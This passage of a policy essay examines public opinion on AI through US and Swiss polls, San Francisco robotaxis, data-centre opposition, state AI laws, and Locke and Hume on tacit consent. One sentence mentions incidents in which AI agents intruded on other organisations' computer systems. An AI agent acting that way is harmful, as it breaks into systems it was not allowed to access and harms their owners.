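The highest and lowest figures came from polls taken within two weeks of each other, so the 22-point gap probably has more to do with the questions than with events. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down developing "powerful AI systems" until "their safety can be evaluated". That wording gives people a reason to say yes and suggests that nobody has evaluated the systems yet. CBS asked only what companies should do about the speed of research and development. In the Quinnipiac poll 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll.

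YouGov conducted both polls, about two weeks apart, yet got 55% for CBS and 71% for *The Economist*. One sample consisted of adults and the other of registered voters, which may account for a little of the difference. But the questions also differed. *The Economist* asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, while CBS asked what companies should do. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because they worry about China. Republicans in particular seem to have made this distinction. In the *Economist* poll, 59% of them said AI was advancing too quickly, but in the CBS poll only 41% wanted companies to slow down or stop.

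There is therefore a majority whichever question is asked, though its size varies. No more than 8% of people in any of the five polls wanted AI to go faster. An NBC News poll of registered voters asked a different question and found that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The four autumn polls followed several incidents in which AI agents intruded on other organisations' computer systems, and those incidents may have made concern more widespread. But a majority were already worried in Fox's January poll, and Quinnipiac had recorded its 11-point rise by March.

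None of these questions measures whether people accept the AI they already have, so the polls are better evidence that people have not consented to the next step in the rollout than that they reject existing AI.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* put the same questions to 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both samples were representative of the population by age, gender, language, education and political orientation. The survey told people to think of AI systems already in use and their obvious successors, not robots from films. It then asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, ranging from identifying fake news and setting an insurance premium to ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

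Average acceptance fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions. Most of the change came from a six-point rise in the share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all". The share who found it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%, and the answers in between changed little. The share who wanted only humans to make such decisions, without advice from AI, rose from 18% to 26%.

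Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees, while people with less education became more critical. Acceptance fell significantly among women for five of the seven decisions, but among men only for loans.

This is the clearest evidence that acceptance of AI can fall while AI spreads. But the people surveyed had not been living with the systems they were judging. Hardly any of them would have had an algorithm decide whether to release them from prison, for example. They had instead encountered ChatGPT, which 96% had heard of and 15% used regularly, and a great deal of news about AI, as the share of Swiss news articles mentioning it had tripled. The study therefore shows how opinion changed as AI became a public issue, not how it changes when a particular system becomes part of daily life. It also has no comparison group, so something else could have reduced acceptance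 over those 17 months.

Pew Research Center asked its question in 24 other countries in 2025, and in most of them a smaller share of people were mainly concerned about AI than in the United States. The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, but about half in Italy and Australia.

Exposure doesn't explain this pattern well. South Koreans are among the world's keenest users of new technology, while many Indians had heard little or nothing about AI, yet people in both countries gave similar answers. Their expectations of economic growth and trust in government may matter more. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that attitudes also depend heavily on what the AI is for. People tend to be more supportive when it assists human judgement, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it replaces that judgement or threatens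 their rights. More than a quarter of the studies covered the United States, and most of the rest covered other rich countries, so researchers know less about the countries where AI may be most welcome.

### Are people who use AI more favourable to it?

Surveys that compare users with non-users seem more encouraging for AI developers. Gallup's *AI* (2025) reports that Americans were evenly split on whether AI was just the latest in a long line of useful technologies or something very different that threatened to harm people. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% saw it as the latest useful technology, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow".

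*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) points to the same conclusion. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their predictions and methods before collecting data. They listed 100 ways of using or treating AI, and 589 Americans each rated 12 of them on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, at 6.0, and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest, at 1.3.

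People with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22. Differences in experience can statistically account for about 5% of the differences in acceptance. The correlation with experience of a particular use was typically somewhat higher for personal uses (0.34) than for uses by organisations (0.21).

The result for organisations is more interesting, because people often don't choose whether an employer or a bank uses AI on them. If the link existed only because keen people tried AI and then reported liking it, it should have been much weaker there. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with experience of a use saw more benefit in it and less risk and dishonesty, and that such perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. Because the researchers measured everything at one time, this fits equally well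 with people learning from encountering AI and with people who already favoured AI judging it more positively. People who dislike AI may also avoid some of the jobs and companies that use it.

Some surveys find little difference between AI users and other people in how much they worry about AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with 50% of all Americans. Quinnipiac University found that people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50%, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. People can regard AI as a normal technology and still worry about it.

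Users also don't seem to know much more about AI than anyone else. Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average and the whole sample got 48%, even though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% overall. Someone who guessed every answer would have got about half right. Users may still have learned other things, such as which tasks a chatbot does well, but the results give some support to critics who say that familiarity with AI makes people more confident without giving them much understanding.

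### What happens to approval as use spreads?

Suppose 30 people in a town of 100 use AI, and 60% of users and 20% of non-users approve of it. Then 18 users and 14 non-users approve, or 32% of the town. If another 30 people start using AI, the effect on approval depends on why the original users were more favourable than non-users.

If using AI makes people approve of it, the newcomers will come to approve at the same rate as existing users. Then 36 of the 60 users and 8 of the 40 non-users will approve, and overall approval will rise to 44%. But perhaps users already approved of AI before they started using it, and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 12 of the 14 non-users who already approved are among the newcomers.

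| | Approval among users | Approval among non-users | Approval in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with 30 users | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| After, if use creates approval | 60% | 20% | 44% |
| After, if nobody changes their mind | 50% | 5% | 32% |

In the last row, the gap between users and non-users has grown from 40 points to 45, although nobody has changed their mind. A company would be wrong to cite this gap as proof that people love its product once they try it. Only the figure for the whole town shows whether anyone has been won over.

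If approval in the town falls instead, say to 28%, there are two possible explanations. Using AI may make people approve of it, in which case something else, such as bad news about jobs, has lowered approval by 16 points. Or users may have been favourable to begin with, in which case the bad news has lowered approval by only 4 points.

The real figures look more like the town where approval stays flat or falls. The share of Americans in the Rutgers surveys who had used a major AI tool grew by 22 points. In Gallup's poll, daily users were 36 points more favourable than non-users. If new users had shifted by that much, overall opinion should have improved by about 8 points, but confidence in AI barely changed. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions. Most new users are also not daily users, so the expected gain would be smaller.

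Over shorter periods, the expected gain from use is too small to detect. The share of people who had never used AI tools fell by only 6 points between the two Quinnipiac polls. Even with a 36-point effect, that drop would have improved opinion by about 2 points, less than the margin of error. Use may therefore have improved opinion even as pessimism grew in those polls, but any benefit was much smaller than the effect of whatever was pushing opinion the other way.

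Researchers could settle the question by taking a group of people without access to AI and giving access to a random half. Without such experiments, the gap in acceptance between users and non-users is weak evidence that using AI makes people more willing to accept it.

### San Francisco and its robotaxis

San Franciscans have lived with robotaxis longer than almost anyone. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls on whether the city's voters supported allowing driverless vehicles to operate there and carry passengers. In September 2023, 44% supported this and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it. Strong support doubled to 38%, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

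GrowSF is a local advocacy group that clearly favors Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and runs most of the city's robotaxis. Another of GrowSF's pages is titled *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). But an outside polling firm interviewed 802 voters for the 2025 survey, and the question was reasonably neutral.

In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% thought self-driving cars were a good thing, 18% had a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings, according to the article as it appeared in Mass Transit. The 42% is well below the 67% in GrowSF's poll, but the *Chronicle* let people choose a middle answer. If people with mixed or no views are left out of both polls, each shows 70% in favour. The *Chronicle* poll also suggests that many of the 67% who would allow robotaxis have reservations about them.

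The starting point may exaggerate the change. In 2023 San Francisco also had robotaxis from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and GrowSF itself says some high-profile incidents, particularly with Cruise, had made people more sceptical. Activists were disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. As in Stockholm just before its trial, pollsters may have measured opinion near its lowest point, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. By 2025 Cruise had closed its robotaxi business, and voters were judging a different and better service.

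Opposition to driverless taxis fell by 22 points in San Francisco but barely changed nationally over about the same time. In 2023 YouGov found that 56% of Americans opposed allowing them in their own town. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) put opposition at 58% that September, with 24% in support.

Opinion elsewhere may now be starting to shift. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey from May, support had risen 7 points since the earlier survey, to 31%, and opposition had fallen to 51%. The share who were worried about driverless cars had fallen from 75% to 69%, while the share who said driverless taxis were available in their town had risen from 12% to 19%. Local exposure could explain the whole rise in support only if everyone who newly had the service had become a supporter, so something that reached other Americans must have contributed too.

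Opinion in cities that have only just got robotaxis, or are still waiting for them, is closer to national opinion than to San Francisco's. In Denver in August 2026, 10% of voters had ridden in one, 32% were likely to and 58% were unlikely to, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). City & State's *Poll* (2026) reports that 32% of New Yorkers were interested in a ride. In London, where passengers could not yet use robotaxis, 29% supported their introduction and 42% opposed it, according to GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a YouGov poll for the Greater London Authority.

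These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of exposure, because companies don't choose their cities at random. Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Marist Poll found in 2025 that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14% in suburbs and 3% in small towns. Waymo started in large cities, so it would have found more support there even if its cars had changed nobody's mind. San Francisco's change over time is better evidence because it compares the city with itself.

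### Safety, riding or mere presence?

Safety is the reason supporters give most often. When GrowSF's pollsters asked them to explain their view in their own words, 30% said that the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said that they were safer than ride-hailing services such as Uber. The belief is reasonable, since a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported by Axios (2026) in July, found that Waymo's robotaxis had fewer crashes than human drivers. The study came too late to influence the 2025 poll, but Waymo had been publishing similar results of its own.

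Confidence in the safety of driverless cars rose nationally along with support. Between the two most recent YouGov surveys, the share who thought that widespread driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries fell from 42% to 34%, and the share who thought they would reduce them rose from 16% to 21%. Still, only 7% in each survey thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than one driven by an average person.

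Waymo's published record was available to everyone, so it cannot by itself explain why San Franciscans changed their minds so much more than other Americans. Unlike those other Americans, San Franciscans could also watch the cars every day or ride in them.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are more comfortable with riding in one. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of other people. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a larger survey of 8,567 adults, which used a looser definition of comfort and found that 72% of past riders and 21% of others would be comfortable riding alone.

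Selection must account for some of that gap. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with only some college education, and people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65. The groups that rode most were also more comfortable with driverless cars in general, and people who are terrified of the cars will not try one.

Riding alone could explain the 23-point rise in support in San Francisco only if it were both common and very persuasive. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, support was 51 points higher among riders than among others. If a first ride raised support by that much, about 45% of the city's voters would have needed to take one between the two polls. That is conceivable, since Waymo opened to everyone in the city in June 2024. But the true effect of a ride is surely smaller than 51 points, so people who only saw the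 cars from the pavement probably changed their minds too.

Those people may have simply got used to the cars, which would be normalization. About 12% of GrowSF's supporters said that driverless cars were the way of the future, which is more a prediction than a reason for wanting them. People can come to see a technology as inevitable without thinking better of it. In an October 2025 Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald, 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common soon, up from 19% in 2018, but the share who thought they were the safest option fell from 18% to 13%.

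But robotaxis did not become popular in San Francisco just by being on the streets. They were already a familiar sight by September 2023, when most voters opposed them. Support rose after the more accident-prone company had left and the remaining one had driven millions of miles with few serious crashes, which is consistent with people learning from how the cars behaved. Habituation may well have helped too. It could explain why opinion was still favourable in the *Chronicle* poll after a power cut in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymos stuck at junctions, but people could also have reasonably judged that the cars' good record over two years outweighed one night of failures.

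Comparing San Francisco with cities where robotaxis are as common but perform worse could help separate learning from habituation. Denver would be a useful comparison because Waymo has already had trouble with roadworks there. In August 2026, one of its cars spent about an hour making U-turns around construction before stopping in a traffic lane.

Even if San Francisco's experience with robotaxis is a case of learning, it may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. Anyone at a junction can see whether a robotaxi stops for pedestrians and compare it with human drivers, whereas a job applicant usually can't see why an algorithm rejected her. Robotaxis also do one job in much the same way from year to year, which is not true of chatbots.

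Liking robotaxis also does not make people willing to leave the decisions to companies. Three-quarters of Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were as likely to think so as people who had not.

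## Can public opposition still stop or change an AI deployment?

Opponents of AI data centres won many local fights in 2025 and 2026, but opponents of AI products rarely stopped a product from reaching users. This is in large part because a company needs approval to build a data centre from officials who usually answer to local voters, but it can change a chatbot without asking anyone.

Public opinion can influence a company in several ways. Voters can replace politicians or vote on a question directly, legislatures can regulate or ban, and local officials can withhold permits. Courts can enforce the law, though they seldom consider whether people want the product. Workers can also refuse. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from making them use AI. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts after a union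 disputed its claim that an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls.

Customers have influence if the company fears losing them. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. People who object to AI and never pay for it don't have this influence over OpenAI.

### When does policy follow opinion?

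The best-known study of how much ordinary Americans influence their government is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent Americans, recorded the main interest groups' positions, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Middle-income people's views predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put all three groups in one equation, the influence of middle-income people fell almost to zero, while the affluent and the interest groups kept most of theirs.

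Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate statistically. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those, a small advantage. Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only when the rich agree have little power of their own. This seems right, but for AI it matters more whether the rich do agree.

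Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, but had a stronger preference for government control rather than self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach fits public preferences least well of the major powers' approaches, even among Americans. The proposals did not include costs, however, so the experiment cannot show what people would give up for safer AI.

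Gilens and Page also found that American government resists change of any kind. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. That inertia helps whoever is already acting legally. Legislative inaction lets a product through if it needs no permission, but can block one that needs a new law.

Public opinion affects policy more when people are paying attention. Lax and Phillips (2012) studied 39 policies across the American states and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business does best in "quiet politics", where the subject is technical and few voters follow it. AI is now a prominent issue, but most individual decisions about it still get little attention. For example, a voter with strong views about superintelligence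 may never hear that an app has changed its data settings.

### Why can a hostile public fail to stop a product?

Public opposition can fail partly because people use products they dislike. Their subscriptions and the adverts they see help fund these products, and a company can cite their use as evidence of demand or ask them to lobby for the product, as Uber did.

Opposition may also fail to form because the harm to each person is often too small to organise around. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a software change costs each of 100 million users $3 worth of privacy a year and earns the company $200 million. The users lose more in total, but hardly any of them will spend an evening fighting over $3, while the company can easily afford lobbyists. Opposition is more likely to form against a data centre that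 brings noise and higher bills to 2,000 households, because each household has a lot to lose and many already know one another.

By the time people know what a technology does, refusing it can also be too expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and one of David Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. Car makers had designed engines for leaded fuel and refineries had invested in producing it, so by the time the health risks were well understood, removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refineries. Governments did eventually remove it, which shows that late refusal is expensive but possible. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct cheaply, since nobody can reliably predict which ones will do harm.

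Path dependence is the idea that early choices narrow later ones, often because each decision to adopt something makes further adoption more worthwhile. The result is lock-in, where stopping is much harder than refusing would have been. For example, a city's housing office that starts using an AI system to assess requests for help with rent might later find it hard to stop.

| Year | What the office does | Cost of going back |
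|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests the system while 40 caseworkers carry on as before | $50,000 |
| 2 | Does not replace 15 caseworkers who leave | $600,000 |
| 3 | Redesigns its forms and records around the system | $1 million |
| 4 | Connects the system to other city departments | $1.5 million |

If the city finds that the system's wrong refusals cause $250,000 of harm a year, switching back in the first year pays for itself in about ten weeks. If the city waits until the fourth year, switching back takes six years to pay for itself, which is longer than most mayors' terms. Reversal can become this much harder even if nobody in the office has grown fond of the system and the public still hates it.

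The city could probably switch to a rival company's system at a lower cost. Competition between suppliers therefore protects a public service from dependence on one company, but does little to reduce its dependence on AI.

### Data centres

Data centres house the computers that run AI and other online services. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, roughly matching the whole of 2025. The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). But the $130 billion combines blocked projects with delayed ones, and a data centre that opens a year late can still run AI for decades. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed findings, so it has some incentive to make the opposition look important.

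Voters were even more decisive than councils. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that by the day after the November midterms, Americans had voted on 47 local data-centre measures that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the results exaggerate national hostility. They would still be very hard to explain if people had become used to data centres.

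These voters were not necessarily rejecting AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure among their concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also points to pollution, and to Black environmental organisers who had been fighting the issue for years. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may be happy for the same computers to run in another state.

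Public opposition may change a project without stopping it, even when it wins an outright refusal. In August 2025, after residents objected, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. In response, the developer pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system designed to use far less water.

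Many of the official decisions in 2026 were delays. On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes this as the first statewide moratorium. It lasts for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026) puts the value of the halted work at $10 billion.

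Maine had nearly become the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. In April its legislature voted to freeze permits for those above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it would hurt a part of the state that needed an economic boost (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, accused Mills of resisting the will of the majority, according to WTOP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026). Sachs also said that several projects had become public only after she proposed the bill, which suggests that secrecy had protected them from opposition.

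Some pauses are weaker than they sound. Greenwood reports that Memphis's council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium and then passed one of 135 days. Boise's council approved a moratorium in November when the city had no applications for the kind of data centre it covered. Edmond, Oklahoma, has only postponed its decision, extending its pause until June 2027 to give officials time to consider regulations.

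Conditions on new projects may have a longer effect. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided that residents must approve major projects that receive tax benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) committed to covering its own energy costs so that its operations would not raise electricity prices, and supported rules requiring all data centres to do the same. If companies keep such promises, local opposition will have made AI more expensive to build without reducing what it does.

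### Robotaxis in San Diego and New York

In January 2026 the board of San Diego's transit agency voted 12–1 to oppose expanding driverless car services without local oversight. It wanted the state to restore communities' right to vote on whether the cars could operate, according to Times of San Diego (2026). A statement in City of San Diego's *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026) called the position "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy". The agency also regulates taxis, so it had its own interests in the matter. A charity for older residents called the vote deeply disappointing.

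The state approved Waymo's expansion in August, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) announced public rides the following month. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains why the protest failed. Commission staff could decide only whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the robotaxi rules the commission had set in 2020, while the state's Department of Motor Vehicles judged whether the cars were safe on the road. The staff ruled that local control was a broader policy question for a separate rulemaking, which is still under way. According to Waymo, the commission had already rejected a veto for cities in its original decision.

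The same document records how Waymo's paid driverless service spread through California:

| Approval | Area | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | The commission |
| March 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Staff, whom the commission later upheld |
| May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José | Staff |
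| August 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California | Staff |

After the first approval, staff could treat each expansion as a technical matter. Objections to robotaxis in general then counted as attempts to reopen a settled question, even when they came from a city that had no robotaxis at the time of the commission's decision. In this way, small steps can weaken the public's ability to stop or change a deployment without changing anyone's attitude.

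But the commission might have approved a single large step just as easily. It gave its first approval even though San Francisco's entire Board of Supervisors opposed the expansion, as Mission Local (2023) reported. A later court challenge also failed. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the court found Waymo had met the commission's requirements.

The company also had some public support. The commission received two protests against the 2026 expansion and 29 responses in favour, including from organisations for blind people and from Mothers Against Drunk Driving. California's governor appoints the commissioners, so voters have some control over them, though very indirect. The dispute is largely about whether the city's public or the state's should decide.

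San Diego's city council voted unanimously in September for a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after an incident at a trolley station.

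By then the state had restricted Waymo for a different reason. From 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred its robotaxis from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

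The freeway ban shows that a regulator can still withdraw part of a service a year after the public began using it. Waymo needed a permit, and the officials who could restrict the service were monitoring its cars' behavior. But they acted because of evidence of danger, after a 12–1 vote had failed to persuade them.

In New York, opponents had an easier task because companies needed the state to change its rules. In January 2026, Hochul proposed letting companies run robotaxi pilots outside New York City. Municipalities could have opted in, according to Streetsblog. Taxi drivers, labour groups and some legislators objected, Newsday reported. Hochul withdrew the plan within weeks because "the support was not there" (Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026)). Waymo had spent at least $1.8 million on lobbying in the state since 2019, according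 to heise online's *Waymo*.

Organisation probably mattered more than general opinion. Around 85% of Americans in a survey covered by KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, but taxi drivers are the ones who stand to lose theirs. San Diego's drivers were organised too, but they lost because the legal default favoured Waymo, while in New York it favoured the drivers. Waymo says it will keep trying in New York, so the refusal there may only be a delay.

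### State laws and the federal government

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected. That December, after Congress had left a similar ban out of a defence bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states kept their powers but faced a greater risk of being sued for using them.

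States have mostly used those powers to set conditions. California adopted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. According to OpenAI's June agenda, these laws emphasise transparency, reports on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, and whistleblower protection. Neither requires developers to get state permission before releasing a model. States can also delay their own rules, as Colorado did in 2025 when it postponed a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems.

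Trump's tone on AI has changed more than his position. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Public worry may have prompted the softer remarks, but none of these statements required a company to do anything.

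The midterms gave voters a direct say over some data centres but a much less direct one over AI models. Someone who wants AI to slow down has to choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration. AI companies and investors also funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. A win for either side will therefore be hard to interpret as the public's verdict on AI.

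### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposed common testing, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents. He also announced support for four California bills covering independent safety assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of companion chatbots, and safeguards against biological threats.

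OpenAI had not endorsed some of those bills before. Lehane said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI could do, and did not mention public opinion. The bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only whether the governor signed them. The June agenda is another reason for caution because it supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework covers the same risks. That would be a good trade for people who want more control over AI if the federal law were strong, but a weak law would leave them with less control than they have now.

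Lehane's proposals go beyond rhetoric in one respect, because they would let governments and outside assessors check what companies now check themselves. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But he did not ask for a regulator with the power to refuse a release, and OpenAI kept releasing models without waiting for Congress, including its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

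### Why buildings are easier to stop than software

A data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually a vote at a public meeting. Its opponents know where it will be and when the council will decide, and they can block it by persuading a few officials to vote no. Those officials may lose their seats if they ignore local residents, but will rarely suffer if the data centre goes to another county.

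A software update may reach everyone overnight, and a person who notices and objects has no hearing to attend. Opposition can still work where a law already gives someone authority over the product. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. The chatbot returned after OpenAI met the authority's conditions by giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data.

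The local veto is seriously limited because towns control sites, not AI. If 20 towns could host a data centre and 15 refuse, the company builds in one of the other five, perhaps at a higher price. Refusals restrict AI only when they are common enough to cause a national shortage of sites or power, or when a state closes all its sites at once, as New York has done for up to a year. Residents who want lower bills may be satisfied much sooner than those who want less AI.

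### Would public opinion be weak without normalization?

Lobbying, competition with China and the design of American government could all weaken the public's influence even if nobody ever got used to AI. Polling gives this explanation good support. If normalization were the main reason a hostile majority does not get its way, opposition should have faded as AI spread, but about as many Americans are worried as three years ago, or more, depending on the poll.

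Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so the government was not divided in the usual sense. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and federal and state governments can obstruct each other. These obstacles also stopped the proposed ban on state AI laws, so they do not always help AI companies.

Politicians cite competition with China to resist limits on AI that voters want, but some of those voters seem to worry about that competition too. To that extent, the government may be responding to voters whose own views conflict.

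Lobbying surely matters, but it cannot be the whole answer. Data-centre developers also have money and lawyers, and can invoke competition with China, yet they have been losing to groups of neighbours. They have no legal right to build without permission, and this seems to explain more of the difference between data centres and chatbots than either money or habituation does.

Northern Virginia is a good place to look for normalization because it has the world's largest concentration of data centres and residents have lived with them for decades. Residents are still not easy to win over. Opponents in Prince William County spent years fighting a plan for a vast new complex, and in August 2025 a judge cancelled the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearing.

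Small steps can still matter without normalization, even if the public hasn't changed its mind about anything. Lock-in can make refusing far harder than it once was. Under procedures like California's, one early approval limits what later objectors may raise, and the body they must persuade may no longer have the power to say no.

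## When does acceptance after the fact count as consent?

Acceptance after the fact can count as consent to keeping a system if people know what it does, can still get rid of it without great hardship, and make a decision about it. Continuing to use the system is not enough, because people also use systems they have no practical way to stop using. A decision to keep the system covers only its future use. Stockholm's voters approved the congestion charge that returned in 2007, but that does not mean they had agreed to the 2006 trial.

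### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

John Locke believed that only a person's own consent can place her under a government, and that parents cannot consent for their children. Yet most people are born under a government and never promise it anything. Locke responded in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent to its laws. He included landowners, lodgers who stay for a week and even travellers on the highway.

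Locke's idea of tacit consent would give little support to a company that made the same argument about people who use its chatbot. He thought that the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who sells his land and leaves has no further obligation. He also thought that people become members of a country only by express promise, not by living quietly under its laws. By this reasoning, a chatbot's users accept its rules while they use it, but they have not endorsed it or agreed to its next version. People who never use it have not consented at all.

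David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that most people cannot leave their country. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about staying. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would drown if he left. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board.

Hume added that people can give implied consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Many Americans feel they have no say in AI's arrival. If Hume is right, their continued use of AI is poor evidence of consent, even where they could easily stop.

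Hume also described something similar to normalization. People first obey a usurper out of fear and necessity, but over time they come to see his family as their lawful rulers. They then consent willingly because they think long possession of the throne has given the family a right to it. Since this consent exists only because the family stayed in power, it cannot be what entitled the family to stay.

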